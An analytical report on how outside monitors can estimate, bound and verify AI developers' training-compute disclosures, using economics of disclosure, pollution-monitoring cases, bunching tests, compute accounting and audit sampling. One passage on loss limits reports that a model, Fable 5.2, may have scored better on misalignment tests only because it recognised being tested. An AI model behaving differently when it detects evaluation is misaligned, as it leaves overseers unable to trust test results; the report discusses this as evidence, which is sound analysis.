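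Filling the gaps with estimates can reduce this bias. When Epoch AI compared training compute in China and elsewhere, it used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of 11 important models that lacked compute figures, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then dropped the models that still lacked a compute figure or a date, which left 2,233 of 2,361 models. The 11 estimates did not noticeably change the result.

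That check is reassuring, but it can't reveal an error in the estimates themselves, which will all be too high if the secretive developers have better methods.

Epoch AI also fitted its trends to the ten largest models at each date instead of only the largest, so no single disclosure mattered much. For models from outside China, yearly growth was 4.8-fold using the ten largest and 4.2-fold using only the largest.

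### Reporting the range that the evidence allows

A monitor who doesn't know why figures are missing can report every value consistent with the evidence. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which is called partial identification. Suppose a monitor knows the figures for a share p of the models, with an average of m, and knows only that each of the others lies between L and U. Then

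p·m + (1 − p)·L ≤ overall average ≤ p·m + (1 − p)·U

The lower limit assumes that all the missing values are as small as possible, and the upper limit assumes that they are as large as possible. The formula does not depend on why the values are missing. More data of the same kind would narrow the range only if it covered a larger share of the models.

The Transparency Index itself is an example. The 2025 edition scored 13 of the 23 companies contacted, and their average was 40.69. If the other ten had all scored 0, the average for all the companies contacted would be 23, and if they had all scored 100, it would be 66. The 2024 edition scored 14 of 19, for which the same calculation gives a range of 43 to 69. The two ranges overlap, so the published averages alone can't establish that average transparency fell across all the companies contacted.

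Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP can be read in the same way. The list has 33 models, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22, so if the 33 are right, between 33 and 55 of the models it examined were above the threshold. Some of the 33 are uncertain too. Epoch AI had no standard benchmarks for image and video models, so it used measures such as users' preferences instead.

Such ranges are often too wide to settle a practical question. Manski therefore adds assumptions one at a time and shows how much each one narrows the range. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but harder to believe, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. If the monitor publishes the range at each step, readers who reject an assumption can go back to the wider range, which they can't do if it publishes only a best guess.

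### Ten models, "most" of them below a level

Suppose the example developer has now released ten models and announces that most of them used less than 10^26 FLOP, much as Anthropic did in December 2026. The monitor can infer that at least six of the ten were below that threshold. It already knows that one used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that the developer has never had more than 260,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform at most 10^27 FLOP in a 90-day run at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

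| Quantity | Range before the announcement | Range after it |
|---|---|---|
| Models at or above 10^26 FLOP | 0 to 9 | 0 to 4 |
| Median model | Up to 10^27 | Below 10^26 |
| All ten models together | 5 × 10^25 to 9.1 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^27 |
| Largest model | 5 × 10^25 to 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 to 10^27 |

The monitor can infer a lot about the median model from the announcement, but nothing about the largest. The announcement would be true whether the developer never went above 5 × 10^25 FLOP or used its whole fleet for each of four runs. Even if the developer had written "nine of the ten", the possible range for the largest model would be the same.

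The monitor could narrow that range with an assumption about how the developer uses its chips. If no run took more than a fifth of the fleet's capacity over 90 days, the largest model used at most 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and if none took more than a tenth, it used at most 10^26 FLOP. A tenth is plausible, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have used about 3.5% of Anthropic's capacity. But one model from another company is weak evidence, so the monitor should state the assumption when it publishes the result.

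A better-worded question would get more information from the same developer. If the developer said only that none of its models used more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the range for its largest model's compute would shrink from a factor of 20 to a factor of 6, without the developer revealing an exact figure for any model.

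## Strategic and misleading reports

The omissions described so far can all occur in honest reports. In a strategic report, a developer chooses the content, wording or timing to influence the reader. Such a report may be entirely true, and a monitor will probably see true but strategic statements more often than false ones. A false figure does more damage, though, because forecasters use it as if it were accurate.

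### Incentives in both directions

Investors and customers tend to reward size. When OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much computing capacity, it made itself look like the larger company. Regulators and rivals give developers reasons to look small. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP usually avoids the EU's heavier duties, and disclosing an unusually large run shows rivals where a developer is putting its money.

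A low figure can also be good publicity, since it implies that the developer gets more capability from each operation. Sam McCandlish's statement about the low training compute of most 2026 Claude models made Anthropic's methods look efficient and supported its case for a lower legal threshold. An outsider can't tell how much either consideration mattered. A motive doesn't make a statement false, but mainly indicates the likely direction of any error. A figure that hurts the developer with its intended audience therefore deserves more trust than one that helps.

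A developer can also present one fact differently to different readers. Anthropic's prospectus listed its postponed pretraining run among the risks to the business, and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei presented the postponement in an essay as a way to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, calls this "Same fact, two audiences", though both descriptions can be true. The blog also lists safety announcements that came close to a product launch or a financing event, but concedes that it can't prove anyone timed them. The pattern is weak evidence, because when a company releases several models and sells shares in the same year, many of its announcements will fall near one of these events by chance. Anthropic's shares rose about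 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but this is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

### Why silence should give a developer away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet about quality. Applied to training compute, the argument needs five premises:

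- The developer knows its own figure.
- Readers know that the developer knows it.
- Disclosing the figure costs nothing.
- The developer can stay silent but can't lie, because readers can verify whatever it discloses.
- Readers know whether the developer wants to look large or small, and ask themselves why it would stay silent.

Suppose investors prefer larger training runs but know only that a developer's largest run took between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, with every value on the logarithmic scale equally likely. If nobody disclosed anything, investors would assume the midpoint, 10^26, and every developer above it would gain by publishing its figure. The developers still silent would then be between 10^25 and 10^26, so investors would assume 3.2 × 10^25 for them, and those above that level would gain by publishing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer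 at the bottom of the range has no reason to disclose.

If the readers are regulators and the developer wants to look small, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion, that silence implies 10^27. AI developers address both investors and regulators at once, which undermines the last premise. Readers who don't know which audience a developer worries about more can't tell whether its silence hides a small run or a large one.

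Only two of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed how much compute their final training run used, so unravelling hasn't happened in AI. Later theory suggests two reasons for this.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some developers will stay silent if disclosure is costly. Let x be the logarithm of a developer's compute and k the cost of disclosure, measured as the loss of perceived compute that would hurt the developer equally. Developers above some level x* disclose, and investors assume that the silent ones are at their average, (25 + x*)/2. A developer exactly at x* does equally well either way, so

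x* − k = (25 + x*)/2, which gives x* = 25 + 2k

If disclosure harms a developer as much as appearing to have 3.2 times less compute (k = 0.5), only developers above 10^26 FLOP disclose. If k is 1, none do. AI developers do face this harm, and Jakub Pachocki's OpenAI post indicates that it made the company hesitate before publishing its loss record.

If disclosure did the same harm to every developer and was aimed at investors, the developers with the largest runs should be the ones that disclose, but the Transparency Index found nearly the opposite. The harm may grow with the size of the run, since rivals learn more from a leader than from a follower. Or the leading developers may care more about looking small to regulators. We can't tell from the pattern of disclosure which explanation is right.

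Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some developers will also stay silent if readers can't tell whether they have anything to disclose. In the example, suppose disclosure is free but investors think there is a 10% chance that the developer has no figure. Developers with runs below about 3 × 10^25 FLOP will stay silent, because they can pass for developers with nothing to report. About two-thirds of the silent developers are hiding a figure, but investors don't know which ones.

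A developer that plans a large run almost certainly knows roughly how many operations it will take, so Dye's argument applies better to energy figures, which a cloud company may hold instead of the developer. It also applies to whether a run exists, because an outsider usually doesn't know whether a developer has finished a new large model, and silence may mean that it hasn't. This is another reason to require a regular signed statement that there is nothing to report.

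An authority can decide in advance what it will assume when data are missing. Under the US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, the Environmental Protection Agency fills the gaps with the recent maximum if a plant is missing too much data. The economist Eric Zou told Resources, an environmental policy outlet, that this gives plants a strong incentive to keep measuring, and that their compliance is very high.

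If a developer didn't report its training compute, a similar rule for AI could assume the most computation its chips could have performed. For the example developer, with at most 260,000 H100-equivalents, that would be 10^27 FLOP, and almost any honest report would be lower. The rule would work only if the assumed figure triggered legal duties, because a developer trying to impress investors might otherwise accept the inflated figure.

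### Why unverifiable statements become vague

Readers cannot verify many statements about compute, and exaggerating in an interview or a social media post often brings no direct penalty. Economists call such statements cheap talk. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled cheap talk between a speaker who knows a fact and a reader who knows how far the speaker wants to shift the reader's belief.

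Suppose a developer always wants to seem to have twice the compute it has. If readers believed exact figures, the developer would double its figure. If readers halved every figure to correct for this, the developer would quadruple it, so no exact figure can be credible. A report that only chooses between broad ranges can be credible, because moving up to the next range would exaggerate the developer's compute by more than it wants.

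For compute between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, with every value on the logarithmic scale equally likely, the number N of ranges that can be credible must satisfy

N × (N − 1) < 1/d

where d is the exaggeration the developer wants, in orders of magnitude.

| Factor by which the developer wants to seem larger | Most ranges that can be credible |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 |
| 1.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, so the statement tells readers nothing |

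When a developer wants to seem twice as large as it is, the two credible ranges meet at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer exactly at that point wants readers to believe 5 × 10^25. Readers assume 1.6 × 10^25 if it claims the lower range and 1.6 × 10^26 if it claims the upper range. Both estimates differ from the figure it prefers by a factor of 3.2, so it gains nothing by claiming the upper range. A developer that wants to seem half as large, as it might when reporting to a regulator, also has two credible ranges, but they meet at 4 × 10^26.

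Developers do tend to talk about compute in this way. Anthropic gave only a broad range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as did McCandlish for "most" Claude models. But a developer that wanted only to keep its exact figures from rivals would use the same words, so vagueness isn't evidence of exaggeration. Under the model, pressing a developer for an exact figure may not help if nobody can check the answer, because the monitor would still have reason to believe only the order of magnitude.

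Statements stop being cheap talk when lying carries a penalty, as it does in a prospectus. A public statement to several audiences can also be more believable than a private one, because a figure inflated for investors may alarm a regulator. A monitor should therefore compare what a developer tells each audience and give more weight to figures it repeats to all of them.

### A false report in the running example

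The example developer reported 2 × 10^25 FLOP and, a year later, 5 × 10^25. If the second report had given half the true figure, 2.5 × 10^25, the developer would have appeared to be 0.60 orders of magnitude below 10^26 instead of 0.30.

The effect on the forecast depends on where the monitor gets the growth rate. If the monitor holds the drift at 0.40 a year, the central forecast of the crossing moves from 9 to 18 months after the report. If the monitor fits the drift to the two reports, the false figure also cuts the apparent growth from 2.5-fold to 1.25-fold a year, and the forecast crossing is then about six years away. The table also shows when a monitor with a 20% cut-off would ask for an update. The last column gives the chance, calculated from the true figure and a drift of 0.40, that the leading model is already above 10^26 when the monitor sends the delayed request.

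| Source of the growth rate | Forecast crossing: true report | Forecast crossing: false report | Request: true report | Request: false report | Chance already above 10^26 at the delayed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at 0.40 | 9 months | 18 months | 4.8 months | 12 months | 64% |
| Fitted to the two reports | 9 months | 6 years | 4.3 months | 19 months | 86% |
| Blended with the industry's | 6 months | 15 months | 3.5 months | 10 months | 54% |

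The fitted drift gives the worst central forecast because it relies entirely on the developer's own figures, but its wide uncertainty brings the request forward to 19 months, long before the forecast crossing. Blending in the industry's growth rate limits the error, since the developer can't change that rate by misreporting its own compute.

The false figure wouldn't look suspicious by itself. With a drift of 0.40 and yearly noise of 0.25, an honest developer would report growth of 1.25-fold or less about one year in eight.

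Suspicion alone doesn't help much either. If the monitor holds the drift at 0.40 and thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer halved its figure, it makes its request after just under 11 months instead of nearly 12. Even if it thought there was a 50% chance, it would wait seven months, two months longer than with the true figure.

### Why more reports do not cure a bias

Averaging reduces only errors that vary from one report to the next. If every report on a run has the same bias β and a separate random error with standard deviation r, the typical error in the average of n reports is

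√(β² + r²/n)

A lab that halves every figure it reports introduces a bias of −0.30 on the logarithmic scale. If each report also has a random error of 0.05, averaging a hundred reports reduces the typical error only from 0.305 to 0.301. A monitor who assumed the reports were honest would calculate an error of only 0.005 for that average, and would be very confident in an estimate that was half the true value.

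A developer that halved every figure from the start would also show the right growth rate, because the bias cancels when the monitor subtracts one logarithm from another. Its reports would fit a straight line as well as honest ones do, but it would appear to cross every threshold nine months late. If it instead halved its figures from the second report onward, its third report would give 6.25 × 10^25 when the truth was 1.25 × 10^26. The monitor would see a slow year followed by a normal one, and a leading model still well below 10^26. The monitor can detect such a bias only with evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

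### Pollution on unmonitored days

Public data on AI compute are too sparse to show how often developers report strategically, but economists have measured similar behaviour under air pollution rules. US counties must keep small particles in the air below national limits or face costly restrictions. To save money, the EPA lets many monitoring sites sample the air only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year in advance.

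Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested whether the air around monitoring sites that sampled every sixth day was dirtier on the other five days. The study used satellite measurements, which were available whether or not a site was sampling, for the areas around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Little in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle, so a difference between monitored and unmonitored days is probably a response to the schedule.

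Particle pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the stakes were high because a county's fine-particle reading for the previous month was above the annual limit. There was no detectable gap when pollution was far below the limit.

Zou also looked for gaps where no one had a reason to create them. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants without a legal limit. Around 490 sites that eventually shut down, the gap was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared afterwards because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. This suggests that somebody had been holding it down on those days.

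Local governments probably played a part. They can issue warnings that urge residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Even if all the monitors' readings were correct, they could have made the county's air look cleaner than it was.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found larger gaps. When some sites were offline, fine-particle pollution averaged about 4% higher for sites meant to run daily and 9% higher for sites that sampled one day in three. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% at one-in-three sites, too small to distinguish from zero, so it is unclear whether sampling twice as often solves the problem.

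The inspectors also found that 35.7% of intermittent sites had worse air when offline. That number means little without knowing how large a difference counted, because chance alone would make the air worse on offline days at about half of all sites. A more useful result is that for 18% of the sites with worse air when offline, allowing for the gap would have moved the area from meeting the limits to breaking them.

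The inspectors suggested that polluters might take advantage of the published schedule, and that local agencies might switch off monitors when they expected bad air. They stressed that their analysis didn't prove malicious behaviour at any particular site. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a test for whether monitors shut down when local governments expect air quality to deteriorate. The EPA agreed to restrict access to the schedule and to screen sites against independent measurements.

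A count of the chips at work on a known date has the same weakness as a one-in-six sample. Reporting a training run's total compute leaves no day unmonitored, because the total includes every operation from start to finish. A developer that knows an AI monitor's 20% rule can also calculate when the next request will arrive, so the monitor could choose the exact day at random, within a few weeks of the calculated date.

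### Figures bunched just below a threshold

A fixed threshold creates a different temptation, to report a figure just on the favourable side. From 2001 to 2010, China's central government judged cities partly by how many "blue-sky days" their own governments reported, meaning days when an air pollution index stayed below 100. Air quality made up 20% of a city's environmental grade, with full marks if more than 85% of days qualified and none if fewer than 30% did.

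In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) examined daily data from 113 cities over those ten years. They looked mainly at the concentration of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), the pollutant responsible for most of the days that failed the blue-sky standard. In about half of the cities, the number of reported days dropped sharply just above the PM10 limit for a blue-sky day.

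The test they used comes from Justin McCrary's *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. It assumes that nobody can control the measured quantity exactly, so that without manipulation values just above and just below a cut-off should be about equally common. The analyst draws a histogram, fits a smooth curve to each side separately, and estimates the heights of the two curves at the cut-off. With f⁺ for the height just above it and f⁻ for the height just below, the test statistic is

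θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

θ is zero if there is no jump and negative if there are too many values just below the cut-off. McCrary tried the test on votes in the US House of Representatives. He found no jump in the results of popular elections, where precise control is implausible, but found one in roll-call votes, where members can coordinate.

Ghanem and Zhang's 2013 working paper flagged 61 cities, using a threshold at which chance alone would have flagged about six. The researchers found no comparable evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day qualified. They also considered the innocent explanation that cities sometimes closed factories temporarily to meet their targets, which would produce more days with fairly clean air. But because the weather and thousands of polluters also affect the air, such closures should produce a gentle hump below the cut-off,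 not a sudden drop at it.

The test can't detect every kind of false report. In the working paper's example, a city that subtracted the same amount from every figure would shift the whole distribution without creating a jump. Greenstone, He and colleagues later used a different method and also found evidence of false reporting. When Chinese cities installed automatic monitors, the new readings exposed earlier underreporting, while satellites showed no change in actual air quality at the time.

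### Why a handful of AI reports is too few

Ghanem and Zhang had up to ten years of daily figures for each city. The formula for the test's precision shows how much data it needs. If m values lie within the range that the analyst uses on each side of the cut-off, the standard error of θ is roughly

√(9.6/m) ≈ 3.1/√m

If misreporting makes values just above a threshold half as common as values just below it, θ is −0.69. An estimate of that size is statistically significant at the 5% level only if m is at least 54. To detect such a jump 80% of the time, the analyst needs about 120 values on each side of the threshold.

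Public AI data fall far short of that. Only one of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list has a developer-reported figure, and outside estimates can be off by a factor of 2 or 3, which would blur any jump. The European Commission will have more exact figures, but developers have to notify it only about models above the threshold. It can't compare these with models just below the threshold unless it has comparable figures for them.

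A simpler test works with smaller samples. If honest values close to the threshold are equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that all n of them fall below is 1/2^n. Five reports just below the threshold would be significant at the 5% level, with a chance of 3.1%, but four would not, with a chance of 6.3%. Small models are more common than large ones, however, so honest values near the threshold may fall below it more often than above. If 60% of them do, five out of five happens 7.8% of the time and is no longer significant.

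The test would also miss most cheating. Suppose half of the developers that should report a figure just above the threshold instead report one just below it, so that 75% of reports fall below. All five reports would fall below it only 24% of the time, so the monitor would detect nothing the other 76% of the time.

A result of "no significant jump" can't clear developers of suspicion, because the data may be too sparse to rule out a large jump. Economists have the same problem even with far more data. Fitzgerald (2024) repeated 45 manipulation tests using data from 36 publications, and in over 44% of them the data couldn't rule out a 50% upward jump at the cut-off. Fitzgerald recommends testing directly whether any jump is small enough to ignore, which takes at least as much data as the standard test.

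Even with more reports, bunching just below 10^25 FLOP would show that the threshold had influenced developers, but not that anyone had lied. Unlike a city, which can't control its air precisely, a developer can control the size of a training run. Developers might have stopped training early to avoid the legal duties and reported truthfully. The test would also miss the false report in the running example, because 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP is far from the 10^26 threshold.

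### How a limit on loss would distort loss

Pachocki's proposal for common limits based on pretraining loss raises the same issue for a measure that developers have so far used mainly in their own research. He argues that this one number summarises a very wide range of abilities and stays useful longer than any benchmark. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. He expects loss to remain informative however much of AI development becomes automated. Research teams have worked for years to lower loss, and lower loss still goes along with gains in general ability. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives an early warning.

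Pachocki's list of weaknesses includes the difficulty of comparing developers but omits deliberate distortion, which Kaplan argues should be on it. According to 机器之心, the argument relies on Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular value. Under a limit, a developer would want its loss to look worse than it could be. It could do this without cheating, because many ordinary technical choices affect loss without making the finished model less capable. Customers don't buy low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by making it worse. To look weaker on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport its scores, which auditors could detect more easily.

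Years of effort to lower loss do little to answer this concern, because the teams wanted loss to be low and gained nothing by making it look high. At Zou's pollution sites, the schedule produced a gap only where a legal limit applied. By the same reasoning, the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published are probably more reliable, at least in this respect, than figures they might publish under a limit.

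Even a small distortion could hide a lot of progress. Releases scatter around OpenAI's trend by about 0.02, so an outsider couldn't tell an overstatement of that size from ordinary variation. That is about six weeks of progress at METR's faster slope and about eleven months at the slower one.

Kaplan's preferred measures also let a company choose its test settings. In Anthropic's chart of capability scores, Fable 5.2 has 179.4 points and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 176.4. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so some of the three-point gap may come from the settings. A company close to a limit would instead have reason to choose settings that lower its score. However, an auditor can rerun a capability test with better settings, whereas it may be hard to establish what a model's loss would have been if the developer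 had trained it differently.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game a loss limit and conclude that the limit would require either good faith or technically skilled auditors with access to training methods and data. Even those auditors might struggle, because a developer can change its training objective or tokenizer for legitimate reasons, and nobody has defined which changes count as gaming. They still favour a limit, since they expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the rules. They also consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is at least a concrete number.

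Larsen and colleagues are more concerned that developers would keep discovering better methods that they couldn't use under the limit. A developer's loss record could then be accurate and flat while the developer's ability to make a sudden advance kept growing.

A limit could also distort training by encouraging heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan suggests this might be more dangerous than improving the base model, citing misalignment scores reported by 机器之心 for four Anthropic models that went through later training together. Lower scores are better, and they fall steadily as the base model gets larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better only because it recognised the test.

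## Checking declarations against independent evidence

A declared compute figure becomes evidence when a false figure would probably conflict with records the developer doesn't control. Chip makers keep sales records, utilities meter electricity, and cloud companies keep invoices. An auditor with access can also read the developer's logs. A developer could halve its figure undetected only if every source the monitor checks were wrong in the same direction or too imprecise to reveal the difference.

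### How large a disagreement deserves an inquiry

Let x₁ be the logarithm of the reported compute and x₂ the logarithm of an outside estimate, with standard errors s₁ and s₂. If the errors are independent and the report is honest, the gap will satisfy

|x₁ − x₂| > 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

only 5% of the time. A gap that large is a reasonable cue for an inquiry.

The table assumes that an honest report is within 30% of the truth nine times in ten, which is close to the European Commission's margin. The last column gives the chance that the test would flag a developer that reported half its true compute.

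| Outside estimate is within a factor of (90% interval) | Disagreement that prompts an inquiry | Chance of flagging a halved figure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8-fold | 17% |
| 2 | 2.4-fold | 34% |
| 1.5 | 1.8-fold | 66% |
| 1.2 | 1.5-fold | 95% |

The first row corresponds to Epoch AI's "Confident" label, so even the best public estimates would usually fail to reveal that a lab had declared half the true figure. Averaging three independent estimates, each accurate to within a factor of 2, narrows the error to a factor of about 1.5.

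Combining estimates brings no improvement if they share a source or an assumption, as Vladimir Nesov's two matching calculations for the Claude Opus 4 series did. Two news stories that rely on the same investor memo likewise count as one source.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers, which bill for chip-hours, should have their own legal obligations in AI regulation. But a provider is a weaker check on a developer's declarations if it has a stake in the developer, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, and no check at all if the two are the same company, as with Google DeepMind.

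A monitor who tested 20 honest developers every quarter would get about four false alarms a year. Any inquiry should therefore start by asking which stages of training the declared figure counts, because honest figures can easily differ by a factor of two when developers define training differently.

### Compute accounting

The checks described so far each cover a single declared run. Compute accounting compares a developer's total computing capacity with all the uses it declares, so it can also reveal undeclared work.

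Nuclear inspectors do this with plutonium and uranium. For each period, they take a plant's opening stock, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains. The result, which they call material unaccounted for, should be zero apart from measurement error. The equivalent for AI is

remainder = capacity − declared uses

with both terms in chip-hours or FLOP. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, they perform

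100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the developer's declared uses add up to 95% of a total of about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the European threshold of 10^25, so even a 5% gap could contain a whole regulated training run.

The problem gets worse as fleets grow. The table repeats the calculation for three fleet sizes. The last two columns give the largest remainder, as a share of all compute, that would still rule out an undeclared run above each threshold.

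| Chips | Compute in 90 days | 5% remainder | Remainder that rules out 10^25 FLOP | Remainder that rules out 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 32% | Any |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.32% | 3.2% |

OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. At that scale, a 1% error in estimating either company's total would be more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at large plants. If a reprocessing plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measurements are accurate to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb.

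The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so an error in either one can be larger than the remainder itself. Outside estimates of capacity are far too rough for this calculation. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI extends roughly 470,000 chips either side of its midpoint, and that many chips could perform 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Calculating the remainder requires an actual inventory of chips, ideally one that lists serial numbers and matches the chip makers' sales records.

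Averaging repeated balances reduces random error. If each two-week balance has an independent random error of 2% of capacity, the average over a year's 26 balances has an error of about 0.4%. As with repeated reports, averaging doesn't reduce a consistent bias, such as one caused by an inventory that always omits the same building.

Another difference from plutonium makes compute harder to audit. Inspectors who doubt last year's plutonium figure can weigh the stock again, but chip-hours can't be measured after they are used, so only records made at the time can show what the chips were doing.

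### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Two proposals from November 2026 describe what those records could look like. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. The auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see is divided as reported, and that the company has no other compute.

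Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, wants AI companies to slow down and argues that nearly every plan for doing so needs such disclosures. Even a rule that doesn't regulate compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally, would fail if the company could run the model on chips nobody was checking. This is a good argument for a complete inventory of chips, though Lifland reports only medium confidence in the overall case.

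*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) details the procedure. The company keeps a database of every workload, with its chip-hours, chip type, time window and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also link to their code, their datasets and any further jobs they started. Entries for running a model, whether for customers or staff, include the model's name and the number of tokens. They also include the transcript, unless the user has an agreement that forbids keeping it. For customer use, the company also records whether the output feeds back into training.

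The company then converts everything into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. A mixture of AI and human reviewers decides which work improves the models' capabilities, and the company estimates how much hardware was idle. In an invented example, the result is:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development on capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, with no later use in training | 19% |
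| Serving customers, with later use in training | 2% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such a breakdown every two weeks, along with the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were in the wrong category, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time, falling to 45% if a fiftieth were. The reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake from the description.

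Dean and Larsen accept that the basic method has loopholes, including compute outside the company and misclassified work, and don't consider it robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company were trying hard to deceive the auditor. Because this figure is an estimate for a proposed system and depends on those measures working, it should carry much less weight than an error rate from a trial.

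An error of six percentage points is small enough to detect the slowdown in the proposal's example, where capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. But a training run could easily go unnoticed within that margin. For a fleet the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025, 6% of 90 days' compute is 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the threshold in the American state laws.

The published breakdown would also reveal little about how much compute a particular model used. In the example, it would lower a monitor's upper bound on the largest run from 100% of capacity to 64%, when the true share may be a few percent. The underlying log is much more useful, because an auditor could add up the entries for one model and report the total.

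Anthropic has already published one such measurement. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three metrics that the company wants the public to be able to follow. About 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work during one week in July 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. But a single week chosen by the company is weak evidence about the rest of the year, and the margin of error Dean and Larsen hope for could be as large as the whole safety share.

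### Re-running workloads and keeping records in hardware

A log entry may still be false, but an auditor can test it by repeating part of the training. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the code, the order of the data and the random seeds. The auditor picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved copy. This tests whether the declared job produced the model and whether it took about as much compute as the developer logged.

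Re-running 30 of 1,000 intervals takes 3% of the original compute. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, the auditor would pick at least one of them 96% of the time. The re-run results won't match the originals exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so the auditor has to decide in advance how large a difference to allow. Re-running can confirm only the jobs that the developer declared, so the auditor still needs the inventory and the balance to find the others.

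Hardware records could help inspectors find undeclared jobs. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that software built into the chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would have to match each snapshot to a declared run. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of the whole fleet. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 chips, so a sample of 92 from a fleet of 100,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a fleet of a million, the sample would need to be about 930. Checking that many chips is much easier than accounting for the use of a million chips to within 0.32%, but the method depends on a complete inventory and genuine snapshots.

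The simpler checks are closest to use. In an advisory brief on verification, the UN (2025) counted the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify already or in the near future. It noted that compute is measurable and that few companies have much of it. But much of the technology for verification between states that distrust each other had yet to be built or stress-tested in 2025, and the legal arrangements that Ansari reviewed in 2026 still relied on developers' own figures.

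*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes equipment that rival countries could add to existing data centres without exposing private data. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out errors. A regulator that needs verification soon should plan on logs, inventories and partial re-running of computations.

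### How often to audit

Auditors can't check everything, so they need to know how many checks are enough to deter cheating. Game theorists have studied this question since 1962, when Melvin Dresher analysed inspections under arms-control agreements.

Let b be what a developer gains from a false report that nobody detects, and F what it loses if an auditor catches it. Let p be the chance of an audit and d the chance that an audit detects the falsehood. If honesty gains nothing and loses nothing, the expected value of cheating is (1 − p·d)·b − p·d·F. That is negative when

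p > b / (d × (b + F))

The table gives the lowest audit rate that deters cheating. The 66% column is the chance of flagging a halved figure when outside estimates are accurate within a factor of 1.5, and the 17% column is the chance when they are accurate within a factor of 3.

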